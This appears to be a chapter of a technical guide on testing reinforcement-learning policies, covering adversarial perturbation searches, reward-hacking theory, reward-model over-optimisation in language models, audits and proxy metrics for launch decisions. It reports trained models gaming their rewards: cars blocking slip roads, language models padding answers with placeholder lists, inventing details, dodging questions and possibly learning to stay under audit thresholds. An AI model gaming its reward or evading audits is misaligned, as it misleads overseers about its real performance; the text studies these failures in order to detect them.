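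A confirmed failure proves that the policy's robust value is no higher than the return found. Passing a search proves much less, because an untested sequence may have a lower return. Apart from sampling noise, an incomplete search can therefore overstate the robust value but not understate it. For example, the search above would miss a failure that needs two late weeks a month apart if neither week alone lowered the return, because it would not keep the first change.

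Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared random and chosen disturbances on a simulated four-legged robot in *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark with more than 60 tasks. They gave a language model the task and the robot's current state and reward, and let it choose false readings to send to the policy. These readings hurt a policy trained with PPO more than random noise from the same range of sizes did, and they hurt it more when sent every 100 steps than every 500. The comparison shows that random noise can understate the harm possible within a given range, but it doesn't show how close the language model came to the worst case.

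The best-known example comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a program much stronger than any human player, had learned from an enormous number of games against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against the program at superhuman settings. It won by luring KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well, most famously by getting it to misjudge a large ring-shaped group of stones. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat strong programs.

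*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three later defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. Any owner who patches a policy should expect the same pattern. The patched policy must therefore be tested with a new search for attacks, because passing the old one shows only that the old attack no longer works.

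How much weight to give a search for damaging perturbations depends partly on who causes them. Suppliers don't study the grocery chain's policy for weaknesses, so a random test weighted by past frequencies describes its ordinary risk better than a search does. The chain still runs a search to find combinations that nobody listed, then checks whether they could plausibly happen. A network defender faces an adversary, so it should give the search more weight.

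### When a small change in the reward changes the policy

The tests so far keep the policy fixed and change its environment. Retraining with an adjusted reward can also disturb the policy itself. Xu (2025) argues in *The Policy Cliff* that even a tiny adjustment can lead to very different behaviour.

In the warehouse example, the ramp and the smooth route tie because both take six moves to the desk. Adding 0.001 points to either route makes it the only best choice. If the original policy chose between them with equal probability, its action probabilities at the square where the routes split would change by 0.5, on the 0 to 1 scale used earlier to compare checkpoints. With m tied actions, the change is (m − 1)/m, however small the bonus.

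Xu's proof covers any state with a finite number of tied best actions. Xu raises the long-run value of one of these actions by a small amount ε, then derives a reward that would produce exactly the resulting values. This reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)·ε, where γ is the discount factor. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, no limit on the size of the reward change can rule out the jump.

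If no reward changes by more than δ, no optimal value changes by more than δ/(1 − γ), even when the optimal policy switches. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 0.001 changes a value by at most 0.01. The switch therefore barely lowers the measured return, and a test based on return won't detect it, even if more parcels then break on the ramp.

The argument assumes that training finds an optimal policy, that the discount factor is below one, and that the state and action spaces are suitably bounded, as finite sets always are. Its most important assumption is that some actions tie for best. If one action leads the rest by a margin g in every state, the bound on values implies that a reward change smaller than g·(1 − γ)/2 can't change which action is best. With γ = 0.9 and a margin of one point, this threshold is 0.05 points per move. Ties are probably common in language models trained on a simple right-or-wrong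 reward, since many different texts can reach the same correct answer.

Xu also shows that rewarding a policy for keeping its choices varied removes the cliff. With temperature α, the distance between the old and new policies in any state is at most:

```
largest change in reward / ( 2 · α · (1 − γ) )
```

For a reward change of 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.05 at α = 1 and 0.5 at α = 0.1. As with Hussing and colleagues' method, the drawback is that the policy sometimes chooses worse actions.

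The experiments are weaker than the proof. Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter model that reads text and images on three kinds of prompts (safety, human values and general), each with its own reward model. For a second version, Xu only slightly modified the safety reward model. For a third, Xu kept the original rewards but left out about 200 ambiguous prompts. Both changes led to large differences on safety and human-value tests outside the training data.

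Xu treats this as strong evidence that the mapping from rewards to policies is unstable. But the comparison uses single trained models and doesn't measure how slight the modification was. Different random seeds alone might have produced some of the differences, and Xu acknowledges that training noise also causes variation between runs. Removing prompts also changes the data, so the third model doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

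The grocery chain can run a better-controlled version of this test. Nobody knows the cost of a stock-out to within 5%, so the chain retrains the policy five times with its original estimate and five times with one that is 5% higher, using the same five seeds for both groups. It then compares deliveries per week and simulated profit. If these differ much more between the two groups than within them, the policy is sensitive to small errors in the estimate.

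### Does robustness cost too much?

Training a policy to handle perturbations may make it worse under ordinary conditions, but the evidence is mixed. Among McFadden and colleagues' network defenders, the one trained against both attackers scored −40.2 against the direct attacker, while the one trained only against that attacker scored −19.0. For their SQL-injection policies, however, training on sanitised sites left the result on unsanitised ones almost unchanged, at 88.5% against 88.7%. Gu and colleagues found one method that did better with disturbances than without them, though its policies had also been trained with the disturbances.

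The cost therefore has to be measured case by case, and it comes from robust training, not testing. Suppose the chain retrains the policy with late deliveries and high demand together. The gain in every other condition falls by £15 a day, while the result under the combination improves from −£100 to £20. On average, the chain gives up £14.85 a day and recovers £1.20, a net cost of about £1,240 per store per quarter. That is an expensive way to avoid a loss of £9,100 in 1% of store-quarters.

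It may be cheaper to hand control back to the incumbent policy whenever deliveries are late and demand is high, since the chain can observe both. The gain over the incumbent would then be about zero in those conditions, without added costs in ordinary ones. The chain would have to change its criterion to accept a tie. It would also have to test the handover, because the incumbent would start with whatever stock the new policy had left.

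### Can any perturbation set be complete?

The second objection is harder to answer. However long the list, a policy can meet a change that isn't on it, so passing the tests may give its owner false confidence. Success against one kind of change also doesn't reliably predict success against another. Chen and colleagues found that the type of change a method was designed for did not fully predict where it did best. One method built to resist false observations also performed best when the disturbance affected actions.

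Passing the test supports only the claim that the policy beats the incumbent under the listed changes, up to the listed sizes. A failure is informative even if the list is incomplete. The chain can also keep one type of change, such as missing sales data, out of all training and use it only in the final test. The result gives some idea of how the policy handles a problem it wasn't trained on, though it is weak evidence about other types of change.

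The chain can also use the list to decide what to monitor after launch. With ordinary demand, the policy passed only when delays averaged two days or less. If the average reaches three days, the incumbent can take over until deliveries recover or a retrained policy passes with delays that long.

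## Checking during training that the reward still tracks the objective

A policy can level off, behave the same way after every training run and cope with late deliveries, yet still lower the profit it is meant to raise. This could happen to the grocery chain, because its proxy reward omits the wages of the staff who unpack deliveries. Before training, the chain could find that daily reward closely tracks daily profit. Training can still break that relationship, because it changes what happens in the stores.

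### How training undoes the agreement

Suppose the chain's stores have only three kinds of day. The shares below are the fractions of days of each kind under the incumbent, with some random variation in its orders. The amounts are per store.

| Kind of day | Share of days | Proxy reward | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage | 20% | £3,580 | £3,480 |
| Ordinary | 78% | £4,100 | £4,000 |
| Many small deliveries | 2% | £4,300 | £3,600 |

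The reward averages £4,000 a day and the profit £3,888. Their correlation across days is 0.92, because most of the variation comes from the difference between shortages and ordinary days, where the two measures agree. The reward exceeds the profit by £700 on days with many small deliveries, but these days are too rare to affect the correlation much. They also earn the highest reward, so training shifts the policy towards producing more of them. A policy that makes every day like this raises the average reward by £300 and lowers the average profit by £288.

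*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turns this pattern into a definition. It starts from a base policy, such as the incumbent or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if an optimal policy for it does this.

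The definition excludes a reward that was never related to the objective, which is just a bad reward. It also excludes a policy that beats the base policy but gains less than it could. Using the base policy as the threshold suits the grocery chain well, because the chain would otherwise keep its incumbent policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in five simulated settings. In one, a few self-driving cars help regulate motorway traffic. Average speed is the proxy, and total commuting time determines the true reward. The two rewards agree well under ordinary human driving. The trained cars blocked the slip roads, so motorway traffic moved freely while everyone on the slip roads waited indefinitely. In all five settings, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy brought the true reward below the base policy's level.

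### What a correlation guarantees

A high correlation under the base policy still limits the damage, as long as the new policy does not move too far away. Theorem 5.1 in *Correlated Proxies* gives the limit:

```
[J(π, R) − J(π_base, R)] / σ_R
   ≥ (1/r) · { [J(π, R̃) − J(π_base, R̃)] / σ_R̃ − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) }

χ² = Σ μ_π(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a) − 1
```

- π is the trained policy and π_base is the base policy.
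- R is the true reward, here the day's profit, and R̃ is the proxy.
- J(π, R) is the average reward per step under policy π, with less weight on later steps if the designer discounts them.
- σ_R and σ_R̃ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, and r is their correlation there.
- μ_π(s, a) is the share of steps on which policy π is in state s and takes action a, with the same discounting. This is called the occupancy measure, and μ_base is the base policy's.
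- χ² measures how far the occupancy has moved. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows quickly when the new policy often does what the base policy rarely did.

The proof expresses both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). A new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ² times that standard deviation. Subtracting this maximum from the proxy gain leaves the part that must come from the true reward, and dividing by r converts it to the true reward's scale.

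For example, suppose a policy cuts shortages from 20% to 5% of days and turns the other 15% into ordinary days. The proxy rises by £78, or 0.368 standard deviations, with the standard deviations of the proxy and true profit both about £212. The shift is χ² = 0.05²/0.20 + 0.93²/0.78 + 0.02²/0.02 − 1 = 0.141, so the amount to subtract is √(0.151 · 0.141) = 0.146. The true profit gain is therefore at least (0.368 − 0.146)/0.921 = 0.241 standard deviations, or £51. The actual gain is £78.

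The table shows a training run from the base policy through four checkpoints. The mix gives the percentages of shortage days, ordinary days and days with many small deliveries.

| Checkpoint | Mix of days | Proxy gain | Profit gain | χ² | Guaranteed profit gain | Correlation on the policy's own days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20 / 78 / 2 | £0 | £0 | 0 | £0 | 0.92 |
| A | 5 / 93 / 2 | £78 | £78 | 0.14 | £51 | 0.76 |
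| B | 5 / 75 / 20 | £114 | £6 | 1.73 | £6 | −0.04 |
| C | 5 / 35 / 60 | £194 | −£154 | 17.2 | −£160 | −0.28 |
| D | 0 / 0 / 100 | £300 | −£288 | 49 | −£300 | Undefined |

The proxy gain rises at every checkpoint. The guarantee peaks at A and then falls, because χ² grows faster than the proxy gain.

The bound is hard to use as an acceptance test. To estimate r and σ_R, the owner has to measure the true reward under the base policy. For a network with many inputs, estimating χ² requires training a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. The base policy must also have some chance of taking every action the new policy takes, since χ² is otherwise infinite. The chain's real incumbent never varies its orders, so the bound, like estimates from logs, is useless there until some stores vary their orders at random.

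Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace the bound with an exact worst case. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable one. If g is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the worst case is:

```
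worst true gain / σ_R = r · g − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − g² )
```

For checkpoint A, this raises the guaranteed gain from £51 to £65. For D, it changes the loss from £300 to £288, which is exactly what that policy loses. But both formulas change sign at the same point, where g² = (1 − r²) · χ², so the newer one improves the estimate of the gain or loss without certifying any more policies as free of reward hacking. Liu and colleagues report that their method achieved better worst-case returns than the earlier one in five environments, as expected, since it optimises worst-case return directly.

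### Scoring every checkpoint twice

An owner who can measure the target objective at all, even slowly or expensively, can check the agreement directly:

1. Before training, choose a measure of the target objective that the reward does not use, and fix the schedule and the number of episodes.
2. At each scheduled checkpoint, run the current policy, draw a random sample of its episodes, and score each one with both the reward and the independent measure.
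3. Express both scores in standard deviations from the averages of one fixed reference policy, so that they share a scale.
4. Plot both averages against training time, and calculate the gap between them and their correlation across episodes.

The episodes must come from the current policy. Older episodes would only show that the reward and the independent measure agreed before the policy changed. The grocery chain can skip the third step, because its reward and its independent measure, simulated profit, are both in pounds.

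| Statistic | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Average target score | Whether the owner is better off | Small declines within the noise, and failures that an average hides |
| Gap (proxy gain minus target gain) | How much of the proxy gain lacks support | A fall in both scores together |
| Unsupported share (1 − target gain / proxy gain) | The same, as a fraction of the proxy gain | Anything early in training, when dividing by a small gain makes it erratic |
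| Correlation on the current policy's episodes | Whether the reward still ranks episodes correctly | A false gain that is the same in every episode |

At checkpoint A, the correlation has fallen from 0.92 to 0.76, although nothing has gone wrong. It fell because shortages, on which the two measures agree, became rarer. At D, the correlation is undefined because every day is the same, but the gap has reached £588. If a language model added the same flattering sentence to every answer, all its rewards might rise by the same amount, which would leave the correlation unchanged.

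A widening gap between the reward and the target score isn't always a reason to stop. If the reward rises by three units and the target score by two, the gap widens, but the policy is still improving on the target. The decision to continue should therefore depend on the target score, while the gap and the correlation help to explain a decline or show that one may follow.

### How the two scores separate in language models

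*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) established how scores typically change as a policy is optimised against a reward model, a network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model's own score, the proxy score, keeps rising, while an independent score, often called the gold score, rises and then falls.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same curve with a different kind of reward. They trained models of up to eight billion parameters to answer medical and scientific questions. A cheap language model graded each answer against a written list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as satisfied. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one from another company graded the policy's answers to questions from a separate benchmark. The stronger judge cost about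 20 times as much, so the researchers used it only for these checks.

In the medical run with the largest model, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In the science run, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. The reward on the training questions did not show these declines, averaging 98% in the medical run and 95% in the science run over the last 200 steps.

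One judge may be stricter than the other, so Yang and colleagues don't interpret the size of the gap. But a constant difference in strictness can't make one curve fall while the other rises. The stronger judge's errors could still change as the answers change, so the researchers also looked at the answers. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfy generic criteria but add little content.

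Training can become useless even if the gold score doesn't fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models against two reward models, with three random seeds for each of the four combinations. Their gold score was the average of two larger reward models. After 600 steps, between 41% and 66% of the proxy gain had no matching gain in the gold score. In the run they describe in most detail, the gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, and the share of the proxy gain with no matching gold gain grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end.

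They attribute the plateau to a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. In one run with a weaker penalty, the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because the gold score fell by up to 0.10 in some runs with the ordinary penalty.

A flat gold score can also hide large changes in behaviour. When Wang and colleagues asked the policies about studies, laws and towns that don't exist, those trained against one reward model invented details 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 83% and 95% before training. Policies trained against the other reward model learned to avoid answering questions. One of them answered 35% of ordinary factual questions correctly before training and 2% afterwards, when it usually explained how to look up the answer instead. Its gold score was still higher than before training. Few evaluation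 prompts contained questions of this kind, so the change barely affected the average.

The way an evaluator scores missing answers can also hide a collapse. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded a model for citations, legal jargon and length, then tested it on 320 yes-or-no legal questions. Accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.072, mostly because the share of responses with a proper answer line fell from 90% to 11%. The responses had grown to the 256-token limit and the answer had to come last, so the limit may have cut off answers the model would have given. They did not repeat the test with a higher limit, and the result comes from one model and one seed.

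During training, Sahoo and Shenk tracked a "true reward" of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. The final test results imply that its average fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03, because the model gave fewer wrong answers as well as fewer correct ones. Someone watching that score would have seen almost no change while the product stopped working. Tracking accuracy, with a missing answer counted as a failure, would have revealed the problem within the first tenth of training.

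The rolling correlation between the proxy and the true reward stayed near zero throughout, so it never showed a breakdown. This proxy probably never tracked correctness, in which case it wouldn't count as a proxy under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Scoring a few hundred of the starting model's answers would probably have been enough to reject it. Sahoo and Shenk also built a warning score for responses that look expert but may be wrong. The score depended mainly on length, which the proxy rewarded, so it rose to 0.98 out of 1 and stopped distinguishing good responses from bad ones. An independent measure needs to rely on different features from the reward.

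### Comparing stopping rules

A plateau rule applied to the reward can't detect over-optimisation, because the reward keeps rising. A common alternative is to stop after the target score has declined several times in a row, but noise alone can cause this. If four checkpoints are equally good and their scores are independent, the scores are equally likely to fall in any of 24 orders. Only one of those orders declines at every step, so the chance of three consecutive declines is 1 in 24. Over 20 such checkpoints, the chance of three consecutive declines somewhere rises to about 47%, and the chance of two is about 97%.

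*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule of this kind for companies that train many models on shared computers. By default, the rule stops a run after two consecutive declines in the test score and keeps the best checkpoint. The table compares it with two simpler rules on a workload in which 60% of the reward-model runs over-optimise.

| Rule | Over-optimising runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
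|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive declines in the test score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop at 65% of planned training | 100% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The rule cut the share of computing time spent after a run's peak from 34.5% to 26.9%. Testing after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, while testing after every 30% saved less than 1%.

The 1.5% false-positive rate comes from simulated training runs in which a healthy run's true score rises until the end, so two declines in a row are rare. In a run that has levelled off, six equally good checkpoints, about as many as the default schedule provides, would show two consecutive declines about 52% of the time. Even with the simulator's favourable curves, noisier test scores raised the false-positive rate to 14% and lowered detection to 70%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the main missing step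 is testing the rule on records of real training runs.

In the legal experiment, the rule would have stopped training at step 45 of 476, because accuracy on 84 questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45. By chance alone, three scores would fall twice in a row one time in six, but the total drop of 17 points is a little over two standard errors, which is better evidence than the order alone. The rule would not have detected the plateau that Wang and colleagues found, because the gold score there didn't fall.

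The grocery chain therefore needs a noise margin and a second condition. Comparing the current profit score with the highest earlier one would cause false alarms, because the highest of many noisy scores is inflated. When the score appears to drop, the chain runs both the earlier checkpoint and the current one on 480 new store-quarters. The difference has a standard error of about £18, so a fall of more than £30 (1.645 · 18) confirms the decline at the 5% level. If the chain expects to repeat this check, it needs the stricter limits of a sequential test.

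The second condition applies the levelling-off criterion to profit as well as reward. If profit has levelled off while the reward is still rising, more training raises only the proxy, so the chain stops.

Waiting for confirmation is reasonable because the earlier checkpoint is saved. Stopping late wastes computing time, while stopping on a false alarm can prevent an improvement that the policy would have made. Waiting is harder to justify when the policy acts on real customers or equipment during training, because every extra day of decline does damage.

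### When the independent measure is exploited too

The independent measure is itself a proxy. The chain's profit simulation doesn't account for customers who dislike seeing staff unpack boxes all day, and a stronger judge can also be biased towards long answers. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward in their chatbot experiment, but didn't train a policy on it for comparison because they found that a policy could exploit it too, given enough optimisation.

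Leaving the measure out of the reward keeps the policy from learning to exploit the measure's errors, because the policy gets no signal about them. This protection is incomplete if the owner also uses the measure to choose a checkpoint, but choosing among 30 checkpoints exploits those errors far less than training on the measure for thousands of updates would.

Some owners deliberately let the expensive measure influence training through occasional audits. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, an unaudited answer received its proxy score z_p. An audited one received its gold score z_g minus a fine:

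```
reward if audited = z_g − F · max( 0, (z_p − z_g) − τ )
```

F scales the penalty, and τ is a tolerance that 90% of the starting models' answers stayed within. With F = 5, an answer whose unsupported score exceeds τ by 0.4 loses two points.

After this, the gold score is no longer independent of training. Wang and colleagues therefore had two other language models compare the final policy's answers with those of the starting policy. The table gives the share of comparisons that the final policy won.

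| Training condition | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No audits | 66.6% |
| Random audits of 2% of answers, F = 50 | 67.2% |
| Random audits of 5%, no fine | 68.0% |
| Random audits of 20%, F = 5 | 71.4% |
| Targeted audits of suspicious answers, F = 20 | 73.1% |
| Penalty for length | 60.4% |
| Lower score from two reward models | 61.4% |

Frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones when the product of audit rate and fine was held constant. The win rate rose by about four points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5 points). This is probably partly because a rare, very large fine produces an extreme training signal, so a handful of answers dominates the update. The common remedies in the last two rows both did worse than no audits.

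The targeted audits checked an answer whenever the main reward model scored it above a second reward model by more than a fixed threshold. A policy could learn to avoid these audits by keeping the gap between the two scores just under the threshold. To test for this, Wang and colleagues compared the number of answers just below the threshold with the number predicted by a smooth curve. They found an excess of 3.7% under targeted audits and 0.1% under random ones, which have no threshold to avoid. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, which includes zero. The share of answers that triggered a targeted audit rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%, so the policy clearly wasn't avoiding audits on a large scale.

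If the grocery chain penalized the policy only in stores with more than six deliveries a week, it might soon have many stores with exactly six. Choosing stores to audit at random avoids this problem because it gives the policy no threshold to learn. Per thousand audits, random audits raised the win rate by about as much as targeted ones.

### Remedies that change the training

The remedy that follows from Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is to keep the trained policy close to the base policy. People who train language models already penalise the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalised the χ² divergence between their occupancy measures. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, using the best strength for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

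| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tried |

The insulin task shows why the choice of penalty matters. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. An occupancy penalty detects this drift because it depends on which states the patient reaches. For the chatbot, distance in actions and distance in occupancy are equivalent, and the small difference comes only from using χ² instead of KL.

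In the pandemic results, staying near the base policy prevented the loss but achieved only about a ninth of the improvement from training on the true reward. The best penalty strength also varied by task, and the researchers picked it using the true reward. An owner would have to pick it using the independent measure, which would make that measure somewhat less independent.

Yang and colleagues' remedy leaves out a random 30% or 50% of the grading criteria at each step, so a shortcut that satisfies one generic criterion no longer earns a reward every time. With half the criteria left out, the stronger judge's average score over the last 200 steps rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science questions. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, so the method slows over-optimisation without stopping it. The two conditions' peak scores were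 close, at 31.5% against 31.2% for medicine and 69.8% against 67.5% for science. Each condition was run once. A team that watches the stronger judge's score and keeps the checkpoint at the peak would therefore gain most of the benefit without changing the reward.

Training the reward model on more comparisons also reduces the unsupported share of the gain. When Wang and colleagues generated 64 answers per question and kept the one with the highest proxy score, that share was 42% with 5,000 training comparisons and 17% with 80,000.

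*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method that keeps updating the reward model during training, using the policy's internal activity as an extra input. The paper reports win rates 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points higher on a public dialogue benchmark. The updates train the reward model to further separate the answers it already scores highest and lowest, without new human labels. This can help the reward model adapt to new kinds of answers, but if it consistently scores a bad answer above better ones, the update will strengthen that error. Correcting it requires new scores for the policy's current answers from a source outside the training loop.

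## Testing whether gains reach the business measure

Simulated profit reflects the simulator's errors, so the grocery chain can only find out whether the new ordering policy increases profit by using it in real stores. But real profits change slowly and for many reasons unrelated to ordering.

### Why the business measure is slow and noisy

A quarterly profit figure takes 91 days to collect, and some of the damage from a bad policy takes longer to appear. A customer who finds empty shelves in March may not switch to another shop until June, so the damage is also slow to show up in retention, the share of customers who stay.

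Profit also varies far more between stores than any ordering policy could change it. Suppose quarterly profit averages £350,000 per store, with a standard deviation of £90,000 between stores. With 60 stores on each policy, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 90,000 · √(2/60), or £16,400. A policy would need a true gain of about £41,000 per store a quarter to have an 80% chance of passing. In the simulator, the new policy adds £64 a day to profit after running costs and unpacking wages, or about £5,800 a quarter.

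Comparing each store with its own past removes most of this noise. If stores' profits in the same quarter last year correlate at 0.99 with this year's, adjusting for them reduces the standard deviation to 90,000 · √(1 − 0.99²), or £12,700, and the standard error to £2,320. The trial then has about an 80% chance of passing a policy with a true gain of £5,800. With a correlation of 0.98, that chance would be only 55%. The chain adds the adjustment to its criterion as a dated amendment before the trial begins.

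Internet companies run many such trials, called randomised experiments or A/B tests. They give a change to a random group of customers and measure the treatment effect, which is the difference between that group and the rest. Effects on the slow business measure, often called the north star, are usually too small to detect, so the companies also watch a proxy metric, a faster measure that should move in the same direction.

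### Correlated customers and correlated effects

Even if a proxy metric tracks the business measure across customers, judging a change by it can still give the wrong answer. In this invented example, the chain considers judging changes to its shopping app by weekly visits. The left half of the table describes four customers, and the right half gives the true average effects of four past changes.

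| Customer | Visits a week | Profit a quarter | Change to the app | Effect on visits | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | £10 | Faster search | +0.1 | +£0.60 |
| 2 | 2 | £25 | Clearer prices | +0.2 | +£0.40 |
| 3 | 4 | £35 | Daily alerts | +0.5 | −£0.20 |
| 4 | 5 | £50 | Prize games | +0.8 | −£0.40 |

Across customers, the correlation between visits and profit is 0.98, because keen shoppers open the app often and buy a lot. Across the four changes, it is −0.97, because alerts and games bring people into the app without making them buy, and some of those people lose patience. Only the second correlation helps the chain decide which change to launch.

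Estimating it is difficult because an experiment measures each effect with error, and the errors in the two effects are related. If a few extra keen shoppers land in the treatment group by luck, both visits and profit will seem to rise. Across many experiments, the measured covariance is therefore a sum:

```
covariance of measured effects
   = covariance of true effects + covariance of sampling errors
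```

The second term comes from differences among customers. Even if none of the changes had any effect, the measured effects on visits and profit would correlate about as strongly as visits and profit do across customers.

*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with artificial data. The true effects on the proxy and the long-term outcome have a correlation of 0.2, while the errors have twice the variance of the true effects and a correlation of 0.7. The measured effects then have a correlation of (0.2 + 2 · 0.7)/3, or 0.53, which makes a weak proxy look stronger than it is. In the paper's real experiments, many proxy metrics had errors that correlated at about 0.6 with those of the long-term outcome.

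One remedy is to split each experiment's customers at random, then measure the effect on visits in one half and on profit in the other. The errors are then independent, so their covariance is zero on average. The distortion is not always serious. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) applied this kind of split to 15 Netflix experiments, and the fitted line hardly changed.

### Whether removing the noise improves the choice

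Removing the shared noise gives a better estimate of how well a proxy works, but Provenzano (2026) argues in *The Noise Is the Signal* that it can lead a company to pick a worse proxy. In his example, proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the north star and an error covariance of 1.0, so its measured covariance averages 2.0. Proxy B has a true covariance of 0.8 and an error covariance of 0.4, so its measured covariance averages 1.2.

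Subtracting the exact error covariances leaves 1.0 and 0.8. The order is still right, but the gap between the candidates has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.2. The uncertainty from the limited number of experiments has not shrunk, so the company would need 16 times as many experiments to rank the two as reliably as before.

The argument holds only if candidates with larger error covariances are also better proxies. Provenzano tested this on 262 experiments from one consumer platform, with 69 candidates and short-term profit as the north star metric. He split the customers to measure how well the experiments' effects on each candidate agreed with their effects on profit. The ranking of candidates by this agreement correlated at 0.65 with their ranking by shared error.

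In simulations based on the same archive, the uncorrected method put a random pair of candidates in the right order 82% of the time. The rate was 85% for a mild correction, which adjusts only for the proxy's own noise, and 64% for the most aggressive method that reliably produced a score. On held-out real experiments, the methods ranked in nearly the same order as in the simulations, although no single difference was statistically significant.

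This evidence is good, but it comes from one unusually noisy archive. Only about a tenth of the variation in measured profit effects was real, and the interval around that figure includes zero. The candidates also overlap, since 55 of them are mixtures of the same 14 metrics. For those 14 alone, the correlation was 0.50, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.90. In the shopping-app example, where the relationship across customers is the opposite of the relationship between effects, keeping the noise would rank weekly visits higher. A company should check its own archive before relying on the result.

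Provenzano's argument also applies only to ranking. An owner who wants to know whether the best candidate is good enough needs an estimate without the shared noise, because that noise can make every candidate look acceptable. When Provenzano scored proxies on the same customers who had triggered the launch decisions, the uncorrected method scored 0.56, compared with 0.25 on separate customers.

### From a proxy metric to a launch decision

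The surrogate index, which Athey and colleagues introduced in 2019, combines several early measures into a prediction of a later one. The chain could use old store records to fit a formula that predicts quarterly profit from the first four weeks of sales, waste and shortages. Four weeks into the trial, it would apply the formula to every store and compare the two groups' average predictions.

This gives the right answer only if assignment to the groups is random, or as good as random. The policy must also affect profit only through the early measures in the formula, and those measures must predict profit in the trial as they did in the old records. Suppose that, in the old records, stores with one fewer shortage a week earned £3,000 more a quarter. If the policy removes two shortages a week, the index predicts a gain of £6,000 a quarter. But if it does so through extra deliveries that cost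 £4,000 a quarter in wages to unpack, the true gain is £2,000, because the formula leaves out the effect of those wages on profit.

*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) cites a test by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at Netflix, who applied the index to 200 experiments. Predictions from 14 days of data agreed with the results at 63 days 95% of the time. The precision for launch decisions was 79%, so the 63-day results did not support about one in five of the launches that the index recommended.

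A company can also choose or mix proxy metrics according to how well they have worked before. Tripuraneni and colleagues define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the north star:

```
quality = correlation of true effects / √( 1 + v_noise / v_true )
```

Here v_noise is the variance of the measurement error in the proxy's effect, and v_true is the variance of its true effects across experiments. The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose metric A has a true correlation of 0.8 and a noise ratio of 3, while metric B has a true correlation of 0.5 and a noise ratio of 0.25. Their qualities are 0.40 and 0.45, so B is the better choice. With ten times as many customers, the noise ratios fall to a tenth and the qualities become 0.70 and 0.49, so A is better.

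Tripuraneni and colleagues combined three metrics from 307 experiments with a recommendation system, using weights that changed with the size of the experiment. They scored each method by how often its significant results matched those of the long-term outcome, minus how often the two contradicted each other. Their mixture scored 0.67 on held-out experiments, compared with 0.61 for an earlier method with fixed weights.

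Amudala's PROXIMA audits a metric that somebody has already chosen. It asks whether the metric's effects correlate with the long-term effects, whether the two lead to the same launch decisions, and whether the metric points the right way within each group of users:

```
score = 0.6 · (correlation + 1)/2
      + 0.2 · share of experiments with matching direction
      + 0.2 · share of user groups with the right direction
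```

These are sensible questions, but the score doesn't require a metric to do well on all of them. One metric in Amudala's advertising data had a correlation of −0.16 with the long-term outcome and still scored 0.65, because it got perfect marks on the other two checks. Setting a separate minimum for each check would have ruled it out.

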